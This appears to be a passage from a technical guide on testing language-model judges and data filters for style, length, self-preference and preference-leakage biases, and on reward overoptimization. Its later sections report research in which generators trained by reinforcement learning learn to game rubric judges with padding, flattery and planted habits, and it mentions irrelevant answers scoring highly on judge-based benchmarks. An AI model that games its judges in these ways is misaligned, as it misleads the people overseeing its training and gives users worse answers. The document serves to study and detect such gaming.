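The firm starts from answers that its technicians have already marked good or bad. It then edits them in three ways:

- Change the style and keep the content. The score should hold.
- Damage the content and keep the style. The score should fall.
- Substitute an empty or off-topic text. The filter should reject it.

A language model can do the restyling, but someone has to read a sample of the results because models sometimes add or drop facts. The firm might damage an answer by changing 85 °C to 95 °C or naming a part that the pump doesn't have. Replacing a step is better than deleting one, since deletion also shortens the answer, which may affect the judge's score.

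The flip rate is the share of decisions that change after an edit:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of texts whose decision changes}}{\text{number of texts tested}}$$

Suppose the firm tests its filter with the threshold at 4 and gets these results (the numbers are invented).

| Original texts | Edit | Decisions that change | Flip rate | Ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 bad answers that the filter rejects | Reworded in the same style | 5 | 5% | 0% |
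| The same 100 bad answers | Headings, bullet points and a firm tone | 19 | 19% | 0% |
| 100 good answers that the filter keeps | One wrong figure or step | 62 | 62% | 100% |
| The same 100 good answers | Replaced by an answer about another machine | 98 | 98% | 100% |
| The same 100 good answers | Replaced by an empty text | 100 | 100% | 100% |

The wrong figures are the most serious problem, because 38 of the 100 damaged answers still pass. The firm should first check that the judge receives the manual page.

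The style result matters if the generator changes. In the earlier example, the filter kept 600 of 3,000 bad pairs and rejected 2,400. If someone edits the generator's prompt so that every answer has headings and a firm tone, up to 19% of those 2,400 would also pass. The filter would then keep up to 456 more bad pairs, raising the share kept from 20% to as much as 35%. The firm should also run the test in reverse, removing the layout from good answers to see whether the filter discards correct answers in plain workshop language.

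The empty text mainly tests the program around the judge, which might treat an unreadable reply from the judge as a pass. Off-topic texts test the judge itself, and judges have done badly on them. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that giving the same irrelevant answer to every question could earn top scores on benchmarks with language-model judges.

### A baseline for the flip rate

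The 19% flip rate is hard to interpret without the 5% in the row above it, because any rewording changes some decisions, especially for texts close to the threshold.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show that a flip rate can mislead without such a baseline. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them, which looks like gender bias. But when they only paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed 14.1% of its answers, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to gender and writing style. Once they added the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, while chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% level.

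Some effects remain after comparison with the baseline. Using the same method, Yang and colleagues found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. They recommend a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens as the edit under test, because a larger edit will usually change more decisions. So if the firm tests a complete change of layout, a light rewording is too weak a baseline.

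Both edits start from the same texts, so the firm can compare them text by text. Suppose that, of the 100 rejected answers, 3 pass whichever edit is made, 16 pass only with the new layout and tone, and 2 pass only with the plain rewording. If style made no difference, the 18 answers that pass after only one edit would split about evenly. A split of at least 16 to 2 in favour of the new style would occur by chance about once in 1,500 tests.

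The flip rate also misses changes that don't cross the threshold. If a model's probability for "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, its answer is still "yes". In Yang and colleagues' experiments, measures that compared the probabilities for each text detected effects much more reliably than flip rates did. The firm should therefore also report the average change in score, which shows the direction of the effect.

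### Web pages rewritten as encyclopedia articles

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how style affects classifiers that select web pages for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. They drew 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite each one as a Wikipedia article. They instructed the model to keep all facts, names and dates, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length.

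The FineWeb-Edu classifier and two classifiers from Nemotron-CC then scored both versions from 0 to 5. The last column gives the share of rewritten pages that passed a threshold of 3 although their originals had scored 2 or lower.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
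| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the body gives 6%, with over 7% only for NemoCurator Mixtral. At a threshold of 4, FineWeb-Edu still admitted about 1% of the rewritten pages, the worst result of the three, even though its mean score changed the least.

FineWeb-Edu kept only 8.7% of FineWeb's tokens, so 6% is a large share of rejected pages to pass after rewriting. If the filter kept a similar share of pages, rewriting all of FineWeb would let through about another 5.5% of its pages, and nearly two in five accepted pages would have passed only because they were rewritten.

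In one published example, a customer's review of tea with chocolate chips saw its score rise from 0.52 to 2.76 when the rewrite added a heading and changed "I" to "the user". The score of a blog post that invited readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. The score of a lesson on binary code, which started at 4.17, hardly changed.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also tested rewriting on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and the average FineWeb-Edu score rose in every area. In books and literature, about three quarters of the rewritten pages scored above a threshold close to the originals' median. The classifier also favours some subjects regardless of style. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, it selects more pages about education and history and fewer about business, entertainment and travel. A firm that wants text about machines could therefore lose good pages because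 of their subject alone.

The study has no paraphrase baseline, so it can't separate the effect of encyclopedia style from that of any careful rewriting by Qwen. The classifiers' embedding model also processes at most 512 tokens, so a rewrite that moves a long page's main content ahead of clutter changes the classifier's input even if the full page contains the same facts.

To find the source of the problem, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students rate 100 pages using the Llama judge's criteria from FineWeb-Edu. Three students rated each page, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below Llama's, so the classifier had probably learned from ratings that were too high. If Llama overrated every page by 0.77 points, a higher threshold would fix the problem. But the style test depends on whether Llama overrates encyclopedia-style pages more than others, and the average doesn't show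 that. The sample also contained equal numbers of pages at each Llama score. High scores are rare in FineWeb, so the sample probably overrepresents pages that Llama scored too high by mistake.

### Whether the rewritten pages deserve their scores

These higher scores may not be errors, because a clearer page may be better training text. Many developers rewrite web pages for this reason. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes rewriting in clear, Wikipedia-like English as a way to improve text quality, comparable to aggressive filtering.

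The experiments by Niklaus and colleagues support the objection for pages that were already good. Replacing half of the highly rated web text in a model's training data with encyclopedia-style rewrites raised the model's benchmark average from 11.82 to 13.14, a gain well above the variation between seeds. But rewriting the pages as tables gave 14.83 and as mathematics problems 15.31, while DCLM reached 13.77 without any rewriting.

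Rewriting seems to help the disputed pages, which the classifier had rejected, much less than the pages it had accepted. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026) divided Portuguese web pages into a high group, with classifier scores above 2.5 for educational or scientific content, and a low group, with scores between 0.5 and 2.0. They had a model rewrite every page in four styles, one of them encyclopedic. They then continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on each version and tested it on 44 Portuguese tasks, where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

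| Pages | Originals only | Originals and rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-scoring | 37.7 | 41.0 |
| Low-scoring | 35.2 | 35.8 |

Almeida and colleagues report that rewriting produced a gain of 3.4 points for the high-scoring pages and 0.5 points for the low-scoring pages. Models trained on the low-scoring pages with rewrites still did worse than models trained on the high-scoring pages in their original form. The models without rewrites saw the same pages several times, so the rewritten sets contained more distinct text. This should favour rewriting in both groups, which makes the small gain for the low-scoring group more informative. However, the researchers ran each configuration only once, and the pattern didn't hold for a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

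Niklaus and colleagues found a similar pattern in English with tutorials. Replacing half of the training text with tutorials added about 2.5 points when all the text came from highly rated pages, but only 0.8 points when it all came from low-rated pages.

Simply rephrasing a document can greatly raise the quality score a model gives it. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, a generator with no special training raised the average quality score of documents from 3.28 to 4.10 out of 5 by rephrasing them.

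The objection therefore justifies part of the increase, but probably not the admission of most rejected pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz trained no models, so the question is still open for their data. A direct test would be to train one model on the newly admitted rewrites and another on an equal number of rewrites whose originals had already passed. If the two models did equally well, accepting both sets of rewrites would be justified.

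The problem could be worse with synthetic data. Current generators write almost everything in clear, orderly prose, so a classifier that rewards such prose may give good and bad texts similarly high scores.

### Layout and length

Language-model judges favor some styles over others. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other formatted with headings, lists and the like. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted answer minus the share in which it chose the plain one. To test for length bias, Soumik compared answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. The last column of the table comes from LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better answer with one that has superficial appeal.

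| Judge | Bias towards formatting | Bias towards length | Correct on LLMBar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 73.4% |

Formatting could make an answer easier to read, which would justify some preference for it. Soumik therefore asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs, and they chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people are too few for a precise baseline, but the gap between them and most of the judges is large.

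A low style bias doesn't make a judge accurate. GPT-4o showed almost no bias towards formatting or length but still failed on 27% of the LLMBar pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest bias towards formatting and failed on the fewest. A firm that ran only the style test would pick GPT-4o, the worse of the two at detecting bad content.

Soumik also cut complete answers down to about 40% of their length, and the judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. That is reassuring for Claude and GPT-4o, which didn't favour length in the other test. For the other three it proves little, because a judge that simply liked long answers would give the same result. (The paper's list of main claims still says that all five judges preferred the shorter text, which contradicts its results.)

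People also tend to choose longer answers. *BA-DPO* (2026) analysed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair. Excluding ties, answers with at least 1.5 times as many words as the alternative won 73% of the judgments. Formatted answers beat plain ones about as often. The answers also differed in content, so some of the longer or formatted ones may really have been better, which could explain why Soumik's annotators had a weaker preference.

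A judge trained or tested on human preferences can therefore share people's bias towards length, and measuring its agreement with them won't reveal the bias. This is a reason for the firm's technicians to mark each answer against the manual instead of choosing the one they prefer.

### Confident tone

Tone is harder to test because confidence can be part of the content. "The cutout has probably tripped" and "The cutout has tripped" make different claims. If the manual supports only the first, a judge should give the second a lower score. A fair test of tone keeps qualifications like "probably" and changes only features such as formality, jargon or assurances that the advice is reliable.

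*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a procedure that could be used for this test. A language model rewrites an answer to strengthen one feature, for example by adding jargon while keeping the length about the same. People then compare 100 of the resulting pairs for each feature, and their choices provide a baseline for the filter's judge. If people preferred the version with more jargon half the time and the judge preferred it 80% of the time, the judge would be clearly biased towards jargon.

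Soumik didn't vary tone, so his figures for layout can't be used to estimate how strongly these judges would react to tone. The firm has to test that on its own judge, preferably with wrong answers, because a confident mistake about a machine does more harm than a hesitant one.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Developers often use the same model as generator and judge. If that model prefers its own answers for reasons other than quality, it has a self-preference bias. The usual test measures how often the judge picks its own answer on questions where another model's answer is better.

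Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that this test doesn't separate bias from difficulty. A judge that couldn't answer a question well may also be unable to recognise the better answer, and would then often choose the wrong one whoever wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's answer with one from a third model that had also lost to the same opponent. They measured self-preference as how much more probability the judge gives to its own losing answer than to the third model's.

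Their results for the Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaEval show how much this changes. A majority vote of three other models determined which answer was worse.

| Size of judge (parameters) | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
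| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model is just guessing, which makes it look the most biased by the usual measure. The larger models choose their own worse answers less often, but a larger share of those choices seems to be self-preference. Some of this apparent self-preference could still be legitimate, because Roytburg and colleagues matched answers by whether they lost but not by how narrowly. A large model's losing answers may be better than those of the models it was compared with.

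About half of the results from the four reproduced studies remained statistically significant with the new baseline. According to the paper's introduction, the judge's uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The abstract gives the same figure but seems to apply it to the significant results instead, so the individual comparisons are safer to rely on.

The effect of self-preference on a filter depends on where the candidates come from. If they all come from one generator and the judge raises every score by the same amount, their ranking stays the same and only the pass rate rises. The bias does more damage when the judge compares answers from several generators, or synthetic answers with human ones.

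### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on the judge's own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title term for scores that are inflated because the judge is related to the model that generated the training data. The trained model picks up features such as style and layout from the data, and the judge gives higher scores to answers with those features.

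They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts and trained a separate student on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, using the generators as judges. If WR(*i*, *j*) is the win rate of student *i* according to judge *j*, the relative advantage of student *i* with its own generator as judge is

$$\frac{WR(i,i) - A}{A}, \qquad A = \frac{WR(i,i) + WR(i,j)}{2}$$

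The preference leakage score is the average of this advantage for the two students. If each student wins 62% of the comparisons judged by its own generator and 38% of those judged by the other, the score is 24%.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero doesn't rule out bias. If GPT-4o and Llama are biased toward the same style, they will both overrate a student that writes in it, and comparing them won't reveal the bias.

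Using the GPT-4o and Gemini students, Li, Sun and colleagues also varied how closely the generator and the judge were related.

| Relation between generator and judge | Preference leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, then given new prompts | 22.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, then given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
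| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The firm would therefore benefit somewhat from choosing a judge from a different series, though the 2.8% may be too optimistic because the judges in that test, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, may have been less consistent. Mixing in other data reduces the leakage but does not eliminate it, as the score rose steadily with the share of training data from the related generator.

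The judges identified answers from their own students with only 30% to 53% accuracy, but a small trained classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. So the students' answers carry traces of the generator, and these can affect a judge that doesn't recognise where they come from.

To find out which traces matter, Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers before judging. For GPT-4o and Gemini, neutralising the style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. But changing only the wording lowered it to 11.2%, so much of that reduction may come from rewriting itself. The results for Llama and Gemini are better evidence that style matters, because changing the wording barely affected the score (18.8% to 18.2%), while either neutralising the style or removing the formatting lowered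 it to about 14.5%. Most of the leakage in that pair remained, so a firm can't rely on restyling the answers to make a related judge impartial.

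## What happens when a generator is optimised against the filter

The style tests edit finished texts one at a time. A firm that picks the best of many candidates, or trains its generator on the judge's score, tries far more variants than any of these tests. The firm then keeps the texts that the judge overrates along with the good ones. The harm depends on the judge's errors and on how strongly the firm selects for high scores.

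### Selecting on a score with errors

Write the score *S* of a text as its quality *V* plus an error *X*:

$$S = V + X$$

Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and measure both in standard deviations of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average quality of a text with score *s*, which in this case is

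$$E[V \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)}$$

If quality and error have equal variance, each makes up half of a high score on average. When both variances are 1, the score's standard deviation is √2. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the kept texts score 3.8 on average, of which 1.9 is quality and 1.9 is error. If the error variance is 4 instead, quality makes up only a fifth of the score.

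| Share of texts kept | Quality (error variance 1) | Error | Quality (error variance 4) | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

Stricter selection raises quality even when the judge is poor, because quality always makes up the same fraction of a high score. The firm wastes some effort but does no harm. It will overestimate the result, though, if it treats the score as a measure of quality. With error variance 4, the top 1% have an average score of 6.0 but an average quality of 1.2.

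### When stricter selection stops helping

Now suppose that the score equals quality exactly, except that one answer in 1,000 happens to contain a phrase that adds 10 points. The top 1% includes all the answers with the phrase, but they make up only a tenth of it, so average quality is still 2.4. The top 0.1% consists entirely of answers with the phrase, and their average quality is 0, the same as for random answers. If the firm keeps only the top 0.01%, average quality rises to 1.8, because it is then choosing the best of the answers with the phrase.

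That recovery happens because every error has the same size. If there are always rarer, larger errors, each stricter threshold selects for them. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are roughly heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the selected texts returns to that of unselected texts as the threshold rises. If extreme errors become rare fast enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

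Both results assume that error and quality are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. Padding an answer, for instance, can raise its score while lowering its quality. Selecting on the score can then lower quality even without heavy tails. With normal distributions and an error variance of 4, this happens when the correlation between quality and error is below −0.5. If such a correlation appears only among extreme texts, mild selection raises quality but strict selection lowers it.

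Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models to find out which kind of tail real judges have. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, though the distribution of its scores for random strings of tokens was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't establish it, because the study measured the whole score and not the error separately. A judge that scores from 1 to 5 cannot have heavy tails, but it does have the problem of the added phrase, because once bad answers get a 5, no stricter threshold can remove them.

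### How far selection moves the generator

Picking the best of *n* candidates makes some texts more likely to reach the training set and others less likely. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here π₀(*y*) is the probability that the original generator writes text *y*, and π(*y*) is the probability of getting *y* after selection or training. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

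For the best of *n*, the result doesn't depend on what the judge rewards. Let *u* be the share of the generator's texts that score below a given text. Before selection, *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of *n* candidates has density *nu*^(*n*−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

$$D = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 0.2 nats for two candidates, 1.8 for sixteen and 5.9 for a thousand. At 1.8 nats, a selected text is typically about six times as likely as it was before selection. The formula is exact if candidates never tie and gives an upper limit if they do, as with scores from 1 to 5.

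A divergence of *D* also limits how much quality can improve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most σ√(2*D*). For sixteen candidates, this bound is 1.9 standard deviations. A perfect judge would achieve 1.77, and a judge with error variance 1 would achieve 1.25.

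Developers often subtract a penalty for divergence during reinforcement learning. Because divergence limits the gain, this penalty seems likely to limit the damage too, but Kwa and colleagues prove that it fails to do so if the score is heavy-tailed. Suppose that ordinary scores are near 0 and that the original generator writes a text scoring above 1,000,000 with probability 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average score but adds less than 0.0002 nats of divergence. Nearly all of the generator's output stays the same, so its average quality barely changes.

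They also searched for such texts with Starling, adjusting tokens one by one to raise the score. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was too improbable to be worth producing. Writing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring how quality changes under heavy optimisation takes more judgments than people can supply. Gao and colleagues therefore let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, selected or trained texts against a small model, and followed the large model's score as the measure of true quality. It rose at first and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the data:

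$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model and its training data. In best-of-*n* sampling, quality peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β. Because *d* is the square root of the divergence, the divergence there is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 candidates and then tested its prediction with up to 60,000.

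The fall in true quality implies that the small models' errors must not have been independent and normally distributed, because with such errors quality would only have risen. True quality peaked higher with larger reward models, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In reinforcement learning, a divergence penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

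Reinforcement learning also used much more divergence than selection to reach the same quality, so a developer can't apply one method's safe limit in nats to the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train the generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, and correcting them for answer length did not prevent the fall in quality.

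Recent work has asked how much more optimisation a judge can withstand if it learns from more data. Aouad and colleagues derived an upper limit on the gain for a judge trained on *M* comparisons:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{D, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once *D* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation adds nothing to the limit. Data are an expensive way to raise it. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

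The test used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard, small judges trained on 600 to 300,000 of its preferences (*M*), and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For the smallest judge, a curve in √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality. A curve in log *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. A straight line in *M* explained only 57.1%. The result applies to trained reward models. A firm that uses a prompted, ready-made language model as its judge has no training preferences to add, so it has to improve the judge in other ways.

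### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Many developers now train on rubric scores. *Better Call Reward* showed how badly this can go when the score consists of surface features, but a language model with a written rubric looks much harder to game. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested that with medical and scientific questions. Each question came with its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge marked as met:

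$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k* and *g*ₖ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise. The generator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which learned by reinforcement learning from sixteen answers to each question.

The runs differed in the training judge, which was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as reference judges, with the same rubrics but no influence on training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated

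$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

The agreement figures in the table are for answers written before training, compared with the majority of the reference judges.

| Subject and training judge | Agreement with reference judges | Exploitation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
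| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 65% rate counts only credits that appeared since the last check, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the reward was false. Part of it would exist without any gaming, because a judge that makes random mistakes will credit some criteria wrongly whenever the answers change. Such mistakes probably explain much of the 63% at the first check in science. The rise in the rate is better evidence of gaming, but it also has a partly innocent explanation, since fewer correct new credits remain to be earned as the generator learns what it can.

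When the generator was trained against the weak judge in medicine, the reward from the reference judges rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising to the end. So training against the weak judge improved the generator a good deal before making it worse. The score on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, a loss of about a fifth of the gain (the paper's text says a quarter). With the strong judge, the HealthBench score ended at 0.316.

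Larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher reference scores under the weak judge, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

### How judges misapply a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by the kind of mistake. A pump rubric can illustrate them.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a cause and a remedy, and the answer gives only the cause. |
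| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer says to press reset, and the judge assumes that the technician will let the motor cool first. |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the 85 °C cutout, and the answer mentions "overheating protection". |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. GPT-5.4 described each mistake from the judges' explanations, so some of the similarity may come from how it described them. If the pattern is real, a firm can look for these mistakes before training by giving its judge answers that meet half of a criterion or only touch on its topic.

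### A good score on an incomplete rubric

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical generator before and after training with the strong judge. When the three reference judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model did worse.

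| Quality | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the rubric weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers contained more claims and therefore more false ones, although the proportion of false claims was not clearly linked to an answer's rubric score.

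When judging without a rubric, the judges were instructed to count false claims and to rank a short, fully accurate answer above a long list with several errors. A judge with a simpler prompt might have penalised the long answers less, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. Still, it is hard to call an answer better when it is nearly three times as long and contains more errors.

The result also makes the HealthBench score less reassuring. "Contains" criteria make up 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench, so a generator that has learned to add material can do well there for the same reason it does well in training. The judges without a rubric still rated the trained model lower overall on HealthBench questions, though by much less (4.41 against 4.64).

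However, overall quality fell less when the generator was optimised against a strong judge than against a weak one. The fall was about half as large in medicine, and 0.31 points rather than 1.65 in science.

### A warning signal without reference judges

Calling three large models at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the generator's own probabilities. The developer puts the rubric into the generator's prompt and has it write ten answers to each test question. The same generator then computes the log-probability of those answers with and without the rubric in the prompt:

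$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here *x* is the question, *C* the rubric, *y* an answer written with the rubric, and ℓ the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative because answers written with the rubric are more probable when the rubric is provided. As the gap approaches zero, the answers the generator writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with it.

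The method depends on the rubric-guided answers being good. In medicine, the reference judges gave the untrained generator 0.75 when it had the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't, and the guided answers stayed good throughout training. They therefore work as a fixed target, which the ordinary answers approach as they improve and move away from if the generator learns tricks that work only on the training judge.

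In all four runs, the gap closely followed the reference judges' reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With a weak judge, the gap stopped improving mid-training, within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak. The weak judge's own reward didn't show that the reference reward had peaked. Training past the peak lost only about 5% of the reference reward in the medical run, but a developer can't know beforehand that the loss will be so small.

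The gap can't show that a rubric is incomplete, because its target is an answer written to that same rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so their results don't show how often the signal would come too early or too late.

### Planting a known bias

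In ordinary training nobody knows exactly which of the judge's biases the generator exploits, or when this begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a test environment called CHERRL, in which they plant the bias themselves:

$$\text{reward} = \text{ordinary judge's score} + 0.5 \times b$$

The ordinary score runs from 0 to 1, and *b* is 1 if another judge detects a particular habit in the answer and 0 otherwise. Qwen3-4B was trained on medical questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, with one of four habits rewarded in each run: using certain words, closing with kind wishes, praising one's own answer, or following a set format.

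Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. The reward kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues date the onset to the step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the habit have both passed their thresholds. They repeat this with twelve pairs of thresholds and use the most common result.

| Task | Rewarded habit | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
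| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | Kind wishes | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Set format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares good and bad answers from the first 60 steps, before any gaming. A value of 0.53 means the odds of finding self-praise in a good answer were about half those in a bad one. Wang and colleagues argue that habits with higher ratios appear sooner because training reinforces the whole answer. If good answers often end with kind wishes, rewarding good answers makes kind wishes more common, so the generator earns the bonus more often. Rewarding good answers has the opposite effect on self-praise, so it takes longer to appear.

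This mechanism is plausible, and the two self-praise runs fit it well. The other evidence is weaker than the paper claims. The paper says the relation still holds when the bonus is 0.3 or 1.0 instead of 0.5, but its figures for the two habits tested this way show the reverse. With a bonus of 0.3, the set format had the higher ratio (0.88, against 0.79 for certain words in medical answers) but began later, at step 316 instead of 133. The same happened with a bonus of 1.0. The runs for the two habits used different tasks, so other causes may have hidden the effect.

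Difficulty is one such cause. When Wang and colleagues simply asked Qwen3-4B to show each habit, it produced the words every time but the format only 66% of the time. Once the format had appeared, it also spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus.

The two runs without gaming rewarded kind wishes in instruction-following and the set format in medical answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that both habits were too rare for the generator to discover in the time available. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the generator writes at least occasionally. If one answer in 10,000 had the habit and each training step used 1,000 answers, the bonus would occur about once in ten steps. A run without gaming is therefore weak evidence that the judge has no bias to exploit, since gaming might still appear with longer training or a more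 varied generator.

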